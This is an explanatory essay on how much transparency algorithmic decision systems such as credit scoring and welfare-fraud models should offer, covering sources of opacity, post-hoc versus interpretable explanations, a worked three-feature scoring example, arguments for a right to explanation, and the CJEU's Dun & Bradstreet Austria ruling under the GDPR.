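# How Much Transparency an Algorithmic Decision System Should Offer, and Whether It Is Technically Attainable

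## What it means to explain an automated decision

An algorithmic decision system is software whose output wholly or largely determines how an organisation treats a person. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to award benefits or choose which claimants to investigate. Some consist of a few rules that officials wrote by hand. Others are machine learning models, whose rules a computer derived from records of past cases. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, use the term broadly to include models that classify or score people, language models that write a recommendation or decision, and software agents that carry out a sequence of decisions for an operator.

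The definition includes the words "largely determines" because a human official often stands between the software and the outcome. CNAF, the family branch of the French welfare system, gives each beneficiary a risk score and uses the scores to select people for checks by its local offices. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group and one of 25 organisations challenging the system in court, reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that each month CNAF analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores. In Spain, a program called BOSCO determines the outcome more directly by deciding who receives a voucher against energy poverty.

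Every system works from features, which are the individual inputs its model uses, such as a claimant's income or the number of payments a borrower has missed.

### What "transparency" can refer to

Someone who demands transparency from a lender may want any of several disclosures:

- that software took part in the decision at all;
- the inputs, meaning which features the software reads and where the lender obtained the data;
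- the general rule by which the features combine into a score, and the score an applicant needs;
- the reasons in one case, meaning what in this applicant's file led to this refusal;
- the source code, which is the program as its developers wrote it, and the weights, which are the numbers that a machine learning model acquires in training and uses to turn inputs into an output.

Cofone and Strandburg's longer list also covers the relative influence of each input, the objective that the developers set for the system, and the relation between that objective and what the decision should ideally depend on. For example, a lender wants customers who will repay in full over many years, but it may have trained its model to predict something it can measure sooner, such as a missed payment in the first twelve months. An outsider could have all the code and still not notice the substitution. Cofone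 and Strandburg object to debates that treat an algorithm as simply "disclosed" or "not disclosed", because a regulator has to choose which information to release, to whom, when and on what legal basis.

The history of the CNAF algorithm shows how much two disclosures can differ. In 2021 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports worked on a freedom-of-information request for the source code. CNAF released the code but redacted the variables, according to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*, so nobody outside the agency could work out how the algorithm scored people. CNAF now states that it has put the source code of its 2026 model on its website, and its press kit for the model has a section on the criteria the model takes into account. The trade union Solidaires, which opposes the algorithm, dates the publication of the code to 15 January 2026.

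*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes source-code disclosure as only a partial solution, because readers cannot determine a program's effects by reading its code. With machine learning, the code that programmers wrote may contain little more than instructions for learning from data, while the rule that sorts applicants lies in the weights that training produced. Weller (2017) warns in *Challenges for Transparency* that access to a machine learning system's algorithms or data alone may provide little meaningful information.

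Some developers of large general-purpose models publish their weights, which lets outsiders audit the models and run them on their own machines, but the wider trend is towards less openness. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cites a Stanford index that scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, and reports that the average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, with training data remaining particularly opaque. The index does not cover lenders or benefit agencies, but it is relevant to them because an organisation that builds a decision system on somebody else's model cannot disclose information that the developer has not shared.

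### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot see how it gets from its inputs to its output. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this, and much of the later literature starts from her distinction. The first is deliberate secrecy, where the organisation knows how the system works but does not disclose it. The second is a lack of technical literacy, where the information is available but the person looking at it cannot read code or statistics. The third comes from the scale at which machine learning operates. Burrell describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a great many dimensions and the way people reason, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls "cognitive mismatch".

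When deliberate secrecy is the only obstacle to understanding a system, disclosure removes it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a fairly ordinary statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess, but its owner protects the method as a trade secret. A legislature or a court can lift this legal barrier. Spain's Supreme Court did so for BOSCO when it ordered the government to release the source code. The transparency organisation Civio had pursued the case through seven years of appeals, and according to its *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), the court held that neither national security nor intellectual property is an automatic ground for secrecy.

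People without technical training need a different form of disclosure rather than more of it. A refused applicant who receives ten thousand lines of code learns nothing she can use. She needs an explanation in ordinary language or an expert who can read the code for her. Many disputes about transparency are about this gap between what an organisation publishes and what most of the people affected can understand.

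Automated decisions are hard to explain when the model is large. Training adjusts a model's weights until its predictions fit the data as closely as possible, and nothing in that process favours steps that a person would recognise as reasons. A large model may combine hundreds of features through millions of weights, and each weight on its own means very little. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people who could understand such a machine in principle may fail in practice, because it has too many connections, nodes and weights to examine as a whole. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) similarly distinguishes opacity that better documentation or less secrecy would remove from opacity that remains for expert users even when they have formal access to the internal logic. Publishing the weights of such a model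 therefore discloses how it is built without explaining its decisions.

Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, found provisions in European data protection law that address secrecy and the literacy gap, but treated the mismatch of scale as a technical challenge for those who select and design algorithms. They asked what hope there was of explaining the weights of a multilayer neural network, a model built from many layers of simple connected units. Cofone and Strandburg think people exaggerate the obstacle. They argue that an organisation chooses which algorithm to use, and that a simpler one often performs nearly as well. They add that an organisation can disclose its training data, its objective and its error rates even when nobody can follow the computation.

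Cofone and Strandburg are right that scale does not justify disclosing nothing. Their argument is strongest when the purpose is to hold an organisation to account for its design choices, and weaker when an individual wants to know why she was refused. Error rates for a whole population do not show an applicant what in her file counted against her. To explain that, someone has to connect her inputs to the output.

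### The vocabulary of explanation

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases, while a local explanation covers a single decision. Goodman and Flaxman suggest that any adequate explanation must at least relate the input features to the predictions, so that it can answer questions such as whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority, or which features play the largest role. Those are global questions, of the kind a regulator would ask, whereas a refused applicant usually has a local one. Weller gives credit approval and criminal sentencing as settings in which a person needs to understand a particular decision to check that the system worked properly and to challenge the decision if it did not.

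An organisation can explain an automated decision in two ways. The first is to use an interpretable model, which is small or regular enough for a person to follow directly. One example is a table that awards points for each answer on a form, and *From Principles to Practice* (2024) lists decision trees, linear regressions and rule-based systems. Size matters as well as type, since a person can easily follow a decision tree with six branches but not one with sixty thousand. The second way is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after a model too complex to follow has made the decision. Because the software that describes the decision is not the software that made it, the description can be wrong.

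An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model did, whether or not it sounds convincing. Weller also requires that it omit no important details, and compares this to a witness's oath to tell the whole truth. In 2017 he regarded practical tests of faithfulness as an open problem, and researchers have since done a good deal of work on measuring it.

An explanation can be convincing and still fail the standard. Suppose a lender's model reads only the applicant's postcode and refuses everyone from certain districts, where incomes happen to be low. The lender also uses a post-hoc method that compares refused applicants with approved ones and correctly finds that the refused applicants earn less. The lender therefore tells a woman in one of these districts that it refused her because of her low income. She believes this because she does earn little, and an experienced loan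 officer would find the reason sensible. But it is false, because the model never read her income. The model would refuse her again if she doubled her earnings and stayed at her address, but approve her if she moved to a district it accepts on the same pay. The explanation is useless to her as advice, and it conceals the model's use of her postcode, which she might have wanted to contest.

The case is artificial, but models do rely on features that a human observer would not think of. Weller discusses an image classifier that reliably tells wolves from huskies in test photographs but may be relying on snow in the background. A person asked to guess how it does this would probably mention the muzzle or the ears. Weller therefore advises against judging an explanation by how well it matches what a human considers relevant. If the classifier does rely on snow, a post-hoc method that identifies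 the snow is correct, even if its answer looks odd.

Human judgement is also a poor safeguard here because people often accept weak explanations. Weller describes an experiment, published by Ellen Langer and colleagues in 1978, in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time with no explanation, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they said only that they had to make copies, which was obvious and so gave no reason. Weller worries that an organisation could use similarly empty explanations to placate the people its software has judged. Someone who has lost a loan or a benefit will presumably examine the reason more closely than someone asked for a trivial favour, but without access to the model they may have no way to check it.

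### A scoring rule small enough to check

To make such checks possible, the methods in the following sections use one small invented example in which everything is visible. A lender looks at three yes/no features, each of which equals 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- h: the applicant has a long account history;
- c: the applicant has a low card balance;
- p: the applicant has no missed payment.

The lender computes the score as

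Points = 500 + 10h + 10c + 50p + 90hc

and approves anyone with at least 600 points. Three yes/no features allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different applicants, and the table lists them all.

| Long history (h) | Low balance (c) | No missed payment (p) | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 510 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 510 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 550 | Refuse |
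| 1 | 1 | 0 | 610 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 560 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 560 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 660 | Approve |

Most of the formula is simple addition. A clean payment record adds 50 points, whatever else is in the file. Account history and card balance work differently because the last term, 90hc, multiplies the two features and so equals zero unless both are 1. A long history or a low balance alone adds 10 points, but an applicant with both receives 10 + 10 + 90 = 110 points. Statisticians call such a term an interaction. A lender might include one because it considers a low balance weak evidence of careful habits on a new account but much stronger evidence on an account that is many years old.

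Because account history and balance interact, account history is worth 10 points to an applicant with a high balance and 100 points to an applicant with a low one. No single figure for its worth is correct for every applicant.

The rule is an interpretable model, and the table is a complete global explanation of it because it gives the outcome for every possible applicant. Each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of rows, so such tables soon become impractical, and one with thirty features would have more than a billion rows. With three features, a reader can check any proposed explanation against the table.

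The applicant in the example has a short account history, a high card balance and at least one missed payment, so h = c = p = 0. The score of 500 is 100 points too low, so the lender refuses the loan. Some methods of explanation compare the applicant with a reference profile, in this case an approved customer who has all three features and a score of 660.

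## How much to disclose, and to whom

How much an organisation should disclose depends on what the recipient needs to do with the information. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, name three aims for explaining an automated decision to the person it affects: to help her understand it, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what to change to get a better one next time. They maintain that an organisation can serve all three without explaining its system's internal logic. This is plausible for someone who wants a better result next time, but harder to defend for someone who thinks the decision was wrong.

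### What each aim requires

A person who only wants a different result next time needs fairly little information. Wachter and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that the bank refused him because he earns £30,000 a year and would have approved him at £45,000. In the scoring example from the previous section, the lender would only need to tell the applicant with 500 points that with a long account history and a low card balance, she would have scored 610 and received the loan. She can plan on that without knowing how many points each feature carries. However, this works only if the explanation is true of the model and the lender is still using the same model when she returns. A long account history takes years to build, and the lender may well have retrained its model by then.

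Researchers use "recourse" to mean a change that a person can actually make and that would reverse the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse from contesting, which concerns a decision already made. To contest a decision, a person needs information to support a demand that the organisation revoke it. The information need not prove an error, but it must show a serious enough possibility of one to trigger a review.

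Seeking recourse and contesting a decision also put the parties in different positions. Someone who seeks recourse assumes that the decision was sound and the advice honest, while someone who contests a decision suspects a mistake. The organisation that holds the evidence may lose trust or face a legal claim if she finds one. The two activities require different facts too, because advice about next time should concern things she can change, whereas a complaint of discrimination usually concerns things she cannot, such as her age or race.

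The information a refused applicant needs depends on what went wrong. Suppose an applicant has a long account history, a low card balance and a missed payment, but the lender has wrongly recorded her balance as high. She should have scored 610 points and received the loan, but she scored 510 and was refused. A copy of her file would reveal the error, but an explanation that focused on her missed payment would not, even though the missed payment did lower her score by 50 points. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, a mortgage applicant with a wrongly recorded debt-to-income ratio, and conclude that the bank should simply confirm the record with her.

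Discrimination is harder to establish. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, brought a discrimination complaint after employers' software rejected him based on personality tests. He needed to know that better test scores would have won him an interview. He also needed to show that his condition had lowered his scores and had little bearing on the work, which no analysis of the model could establish.

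Huang and Grote add that discrimination may show up only when several attributes are changed together. A model might still reject a woman from a minority if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking every combination takes three tests for two yes/no attributes and 31 for five. If the organisation chooses which results to show her, it can leave out the one that reveals the discrimination.

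A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. To object, he has to learn that the prediction was based on his diet and know enough medicine to see why that is a mistake.

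Huang and Grote conclude that a single explanation chosen by the organisation will rarely give people enough to contest a decision. They propose letting people run a limited number of their own "what if" queries on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and some statistics.

Understanding has no natural stopping point, since one can always ask for a further reason. How much understanding an organisation owes depends on what interest that understanding protects.

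### Two arguments for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent her interests to those who make decisions about her and to adapt her behaviour to their rules. This ability matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot choose to leave. Opacity threatens it, and Vredenburgh argues that organisations can remove the threat with a tolerable burden.

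She asks for two kinds of explanation in terms of rules, a causal one that relates the inputs to the output and a normative one that shows why the decision was appropriate. According to the summary in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), she does not ask for the structure of the model or a trace of its computation, and she accepts that a simplified account may be somewhat inaccurate. The requirements rise with the stakes, so decisions that distribute harms or entitlements call for expert help and for clearer explanations than decisions that distribute benefits.

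Her tolerance for inaccuracy needs a limit. A simplification seems acceptable only if it would not lead the person who receives it to act wrongly. Suppose the lender tells every applicant that a long account history adds 10 points. This is correct for anyone with a high card balance, but an applicant with a low balance would gain 100 points. If that applicant gave up on the loan because of the smaller figure, the simplification would have defeated the purpose of the explanation.

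Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, instead base the right to an explanation on consent. A company asks people for consent before it processes their data, but it cannot tell them in advance everything a learning system will do with the data. Kim and Routledge argue that this consent is incomplete unless people can trust the company, and that the company's willingness to explain itself afterwards is evidence that they can. They distinguish a remedial explanation, which the company owes to someone it has harmed or wronged, from an updating explanation, which users may request even if they have not been harmed.

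The Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and Goldman Sachs launched in 2019, illustrates the difference between general and specific explanations. David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs stated that it did not base decisions on gender. That statement described the system in general but did not identify which features had produced Jamie Hansson's limit.

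Consent gives companies a reason to explain their decisions, but that reason is weaker when a tax office or benefit agency scores people without asking them. Kim and Routledge accept that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary. Vredenburgh's argument covers those cases because it applies to institutions that people cannot leave.

### Do machines face a double standard?

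Critics reply that nobody demands this much of human deciders, an argument John Zerilli and colleagues made in 2019. A judge or loan officer cannot describe the brain processes that led to her decision, and she may be mistaken about her own motives. People accept reasons from her in ordinary terms, so it seems unfair to insist on a full account of the mechanics when software decides. Huang and Grote describe related objections that a right to explanation requires far more than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice currently provides.

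The objection counts against anyone who demands an account of every weight in a neural network, but much less against Vredenburgh, who asks for reasons about as detailed as those a good official would give.

There are also reasons to treat software differently. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk observes that arguing one's case in person offers some protection against an official's power, and that automation removes this chance. She adds that a model's links between inputs and outcomes are less likely to make sense to the person affected. When people follow a model's advice, their behaviour also comes to fit its patterns, which makes the system harder to reform.

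Scale is another difference. A biased official affects her own caseload, whereas a faulty model repeats its error in every similar case, across a caseload that can be as large as that of CNAF, the French benefits agency. Software is also easier to test. A lender can rerun its model on the same file with one entry changed, but a loan officer asked to decide again would remember her first decision. It therefore seems reasonable to require similar kinds of reasons for human and software decisions, but more proof that the reasons given for software decisions are true.

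### Do post-hoc explanations supply what people want?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, doubt that the usual methods can supply true reasons. They imagine a law school that admits students on their undergraduate grades and their scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They generated artificial data for 150 students and fitted two models to it. A simple linear model misclassified nine of the students, and a small neural network misclassified six.

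The school can publish the linear model's formula, and a rejected applicant can use it to calculate what she needs to be admitted. The neural network has no readable formula, so the school fits a straight line to the network's curved boundary and offers the line as an explanation. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, works similarly. The line and the curve almost coincide near the average applicant, but for applicants with an LSAT score of 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, while the network requires at least 3.4. A student who relied on the line could work hard for a year and be rejected again.

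Babic and Cohen think that fitting a new line for each applicant, as defenders of such methods would propose, makes matters worse, because two applicants who compare notes will find that their explanations contradict each other. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and liken the method to a court clerk who notices that every prisoner a judge paroled that morning had a high school equivalency diploma. The clerk tells a prisoner without a diploma that this is why he stays in prison, although the judge may never have considered it.

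Explanations can differ between applicants without being insincere. Under the scoring rule, the value of a long account history varies from one applicant to another. In the law school example, the problem is that the line wrongly predicts the network's output, and nobody checked. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have produced another decision. It can avoid this error if the lender runs the model on the altered file and confirms the result. Babic and Cohen argue against methods that approximate a model, and they accept that letting people run the model itself can bring limited benefits. Their objection therefore supports requiring verified explanations and, where the loss of accuracy is acceptable, interpretable models, but it does not show that organisations owe no explanation.

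The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield questions whether the reasons given for a decision have to be the actual ones. According to Babic and Cohen, she thinks a bank that cannot tell why its model refused an applicant may justify the refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as the applicant's low credit score. But the lender in the previous section, whose model uses only postcodes, could meet this standard by citing low income. Such a reason may show that the refusal was defensible, but the applicant cannot use it to plan or to complain.

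### Justifying the rule instead of explaining the decision

Some philosophers think the debate focuses too much on individual decisions. Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò defend "design publicity", the view that an organisation owes people a justification of the rule it applies to them. It should publish the system's goal, how its developers turned that goal into a task for a machine, and evidence that the system performs the task well and consistently, but it need not describe the computation.

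Pamuk proposes something similar for governments, a system-level justification in which officials would defend the way a system distributes benefits and burdens by standards that citizens have settled politically. She is wary of individual advice because it gives the state power over the people who receive it. If a child protection agency used software to tell parents to move or accept mental health treatment to keep their child, they would have little choice but to comply. They could not examine the reasoning, and the agency would be treating the decision as a problem with them and leaving the system alone.

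*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) gives more practical reasons for looking beyond the individual. A right to explanation leaves the people affected to challenge bad decisions themselves, and very few people have used their existing right to request the data organisations hold about them. An explanation often comes too late to help the person who asked for it. Even full disclosure of inputs and weightings may not reveal bias, and a person who sees only her own case has nothing to compare it with.

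Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Huang and Grote object that such proposals neglect individuals' agency. If a model is right about 95% of people, the other 5% still need a way to show that it is wrong about them.

The lender in the scoring example could publicly give a good justification for rewarding a long history together with a low balance, and still refuse someone because it had recorded her balance incorrectly. It could also explain every refusal accurately while using a rule that nobody should accept, such as one that shuts out recent immigrants, who have had no time to build a long history. People affected by these systems therefore have a claim to both a justification of the rule and an explanation of their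 own case. The justification can be public because it concerns everyone, but the explanation contains personal data and should go to the person concerned.

### What disclosure costs

de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, starts from the assumption that everything should be open to everyone and asks which objections justify a retreat.

The most common objection to disclosure is that people will game the system. De Laat contrasts predictive models with public rankings. If a travel site reveals that it ranks hotels by cleanliness, hotel owners clean their rooms, and guests benefit. A lender's model, however, relies on indicators that merely correlate with repayment. If disclosure lets applicants alter an indicator without becoming more likely to repay, the model loses accuracy.

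The risk of gaming varies by feature. An applicant cannot produce a long account history at short notice, but she may be able to lower her card balance for a while. If she pays off debt and keeps it off, she is presumably doing what the lender wanted. Gaming is therefore a reason to withhold, or stop using, features that are easy to change and only loosely connected with the outcome, but a poor reason to keep a whole model secret.

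How much harm gaming a disclosed rule does overall remains uncertain. De Laat supports the objection with plausible examples from tax, credit and airport security but gives no measured losses. He also mentions research on models that anticipate how people will respond, which did somewhat better against adversaries than fixed models in early tests on spam filters. Huang and Grote point out that disclosure can widen existing inequalities, because people in privileged positions find it easier to adapt to a known rule. Average accuracy does not capture this harm.

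Companies also worry that disclosure would let others copy their models. They often prefer secrecy to patents because machine learning moves quickly, and public agencies face the same secrecy when they buy commercial software. De Laat notes that firms can prosper with open-source software, but he doubts that many will agree to open their models. He treats their resistance as a political obstacle that legislators could overcome.

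Even if a company keeps its model secret, outsiders may be able to reconstruct it from its answers. The scoring rule has only eight possible applicant profiles, so one answer for each would reveal every decision it can make. Models with many features reveal less per answer, but outsiders may still be able to reconstruct them with enough answers. Limiting the number of questions therefore helps protect the company's secret, but people who contest decisions benefit from asking many.

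Disclosure can also conflict with privacy. Publishing the records used to train a model could expose the people in them, and de Laat fears that others would reuse the data for new purposes. Someone could also infer sensitive information by questioning the system repeatedly. Huang and Grote report that researchers are developing methods to prevent this, but that the methods work only if the organisation limits the number of questions. They would set the limit according to the stakes, so a person who might lose her home should presumably be allowed more questions than one who wants a store card.

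De Laat also warns of stigma. If a public model treats membership of an ethnic group as a sign of risk, members of the group may feel harassed and others may think worse of them. This harm is real, but secrecy also lets the agency avoid defending its use of such a feature.

### Who should see everything

De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should have full transparency. They would inspect data sets, models and the use of the results, under a duty of confidentiality. The public would not see the model, but individuals could check their own data and would be entitled to a full explanation of decisions about them. He also wants developers to favour models people can understand, even if those models are somewhat less accurate. He would open systems to the public once they are intelligible and robust against manipulation.

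This arrangement addresses concerns about copying and privacy, since an auditor can examine a database without publishing it. But it requires an oversight body with enough expertise, money and independence. Pamuk fears that technical transparency gives power to experts from private companies and creates intermediaries who answer to nobody. Citizens would have to trust the experts' verdict much as they previously had to trust the agency.

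Confidential inspection also faces a democratic objection. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must widely be able to know about and challenge governing power. Confidential inspection does not meet that requirement, however competent the inspectors are.

Two recent cases give the critics some support. Civio fought for the source code of Spain's BOSCO program, and journalists and campaigners pressed for disclosure of the French benefits algorithm. Official supervisors might have acted in time, but outsiders would have had little to work on if only supervisors could see the information. De Laat's scheme could include such groups, because he mentions a proposal to let non-governmental organisations serve as oversight bodies. Much would then depend on who chooses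 them and whether they may publish what they find.

What to disclose, and to whom, probably differs between public and private systems. When software applies the conditions for a benefit, the case for publishing the rules themselves is strong, because citizens are entitled to know them and an applicant who arranges her affairs to meet them is usually doing nothing wrong. A lender or fraud investigator who relies on loose statistical indicators has a better reason to keep some details confidential. Even so, the public should know that the organisation uses a model, what kinds of data the model uses, what it is meant to predict, and how often it errs for different groups. None of this requires releasing personal records or exact weights.

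### How much people can use

Disclosing more detail does not reliably increase understanding or trust. In 2016 René Kizilcec tested three levels of disclosure on 103 students in an online course who graded one another's work. Software adjusted these peer marks to produce a final grade. Some students saw only the grade, some also read how the software had calculated it, and some received both the explanation and the original marks. Students whose grade was lower than they had expected trusted it less, unless they had read the explanation. Adding the original marks reduced their trust again. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, the level of disclosure made no difference to their trust.

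Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found a related pattern with a program that estimated how positive or negative a person's writing was. One version showed only an overall rating on a meter. The other also coloured individual words to show how each affected the rating. The program was a simple linear model, so the colours showed nearly everything it did.

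In their first study, twelve university students thought aloud while they wrote about an emotional experience. Only half of those who saw just the meter correctly worked out how the program operated, and one wondered whether it was responding to her tone of voice. The coloured words cleared up much of this confusion but unsettled some students who already had their own theory.

The second study recruited 41 people online, of whom 23 saw only the meter and 18 also saw the coloured words. Springer and Whittaker measured the gap between each person's own rating of the text and the program's. Among those who saw only the meter, people with larger gaps thought the program was much less accurate (correlation −0.90). Among those who also saw the words, the correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant. Compared with the meter alone, the coloured words improved people's opinion of the program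 when its rating surprised them and worsened it when the rating matched their own.

The loss of confidence may have been justified. One participant wrote that he was "not thrilled", and the program counted "thrilled" as a very positive word. This weakness was visible in the colours but not in the meter. The study measured how accurate people thought the program was, so it doesn't show whether the colours made their judgments of it more accurate. It was also small, and the participants had nothing important at stake, whereas a refused borrower has far more reason to study an explanation closely.

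In experiments with 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) measured how well people used a model's predictions to estimate the prices of New York apartments. The researchers varied whether the model appeared to use two features or eight, and whether participants could see its internal workings. Those who saw a transparent model with two features were best at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. Participants who could see the workings were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

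The experiments suggest that officials who are supposed to catch a system's errors may do better with a short account of the case and a warning when something about it is unusual than with a fuller view of the model. This goes against the common assumption that officials supervise a model better when they see more of it. But pricing apartments is very different from deciding welfare cases, and trained officers may learn to use details that confuse first-time participants. An agency should test its explanations on its own staff before relying on them.

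### Matching disclosure to the recipient

Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, argue that designers should start by considering who will use the information, because a system that is transparent to one group may not be transparent to another. Their example is a Portuguese system that identifies people at risk of remaining unemployed for a year or more. It draws on age, profession, length of unemployment and economic data, and job counsellors use it to allocate help. A counsellor needs to know why the system has flagged someone. An unemployed person needs to check what the agency has recorded about them, and an auditor needs to know whether the system overlooks some groups more often than others.

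The table lists a reasonable minimum to disclose to each recipient, based on the arguments and evidence above. Disclosure should be more detailed the more harm a wrong decision can do.

| Recipient | What they need to do | Depth of disclosure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Understand, contest or change the decision | Her recorded data; the actual reasons in her case; verified changes that would reverse the decision; a limited number of her own questions; expert help when the stakes are high | Some gaming; reconstruction of the model from many answers; pressure to follow the organisation's advice |
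| Case officer | Decide whether to follow or override the output | The main reasons in the case; what the model does not consider; its known weaknesses; warnings about unusual cases | Too much detail, which can make errors harder to notice |
| Auditor or court | Test whether the system is lawful, accurate and fair | The model, training data, objective, error rates by group and records of use, with the ability to run tests | Leaks of personal data or trade secrets; reliance on experts whom the public cannot check |
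| Public | Judge whether the organisation should use the system at all | The system's existence, purpose and types of input; its justification; error rates by group; who is responsible; the full rule where it determines a legal entitlement | Gaming of weak indicators; copying; stigma for groups that the model treats as risky |

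## What the law requires to be explained

European, American and Canadian law all entitle some people to an explanation of an automated decision. Legislators mostly wrote these duties in general terms, such as "meaningful information" or "principal reasons". To comply, an engineer needs to know more precisely which facts to report, which version of the model to describe, and how to tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one. Courts have supplied some of that detail, mainly in disputes over credit scores.

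### A refused phone contract

The main European source is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and have a human intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

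The most detailed reading of that phrase is in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, which had found her finances inadequate.

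CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had sent her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. That decision became final. Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing more, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged the council's decision in the Administrative Court in Vienna.

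The Vienna court found clear signs that the information was also untrue. The score CK received indicated very good credit standing, whereas the assessment actually used had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The company seemed to have explained a different score from the one used to refuse her the contract.

To decide what Dun & Bradstreet still owed her, the court appointed an expert, who listed four things as the minimum:

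- the personal data about CK that the company had processed to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the specific value the company had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the precise intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals matter because a formula is of little use to someone who doesn't know how her data enter it. Under the lender's scoring rule from the first section, she would need to know what balance counts as low and how many years count as a long account history. She could then work out all three of her features and recalculate her 500 points.

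The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that she could check whether the company had told her the truth. Such a list could contain other people's personal data, so the Vienna court asked the CJEU how to reconcile CK's interest in checking with those people's privacy and the company's secrets.

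### What the Court of Justice decided

The CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The judges regarded the main purpose of the right as enabling her to contest the decision, which she cannot do without understanding the reasons for it.

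Under the judgment, an organisation cannot satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). The complexity of the computation does not excuse the organisation from explaining it, and the person must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision (61). For a credit profile like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result (62). An organisation that claims a trade secret, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see (76).

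The last point invalidated an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. It also means that the company no longer decides what stays secret. Dun & Bradstreet can still object to disclosure, but it has to show the material to someone who can judge the objection.

The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They objected to a bare formula because it is of little use to an ordinary reader, so their objection does not bar everyone from seeing one. An expert acting for CK might well prefer the formula to a summary, but under this judgment she cannot assume she is entitled to it.

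If the Vienna court confirms that the two scores differ, CK can obtain the profile that Dun & Bradstreet actually sent to the phone operator, and the company must explain why that result differs from the one it reported to her. Explaining a company's standard score is therefore no substitute for explaining the version that a particular client received.

### What the judgment leaves open

An engineer could follow the suggestion about variations in many ways. The applicant with 500 points could learn that a clean payment record would have brought her to 550, or that a long account history together with a low card balance would have brought her to 610. Both statements are true of the scoring rule, but only the second describes a change that wins her the loan. The Court did not specify which variations an organisation has to show, how many, or whether it must change several items at once. (Methods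 for finding suitable changes have a literature of their own.)

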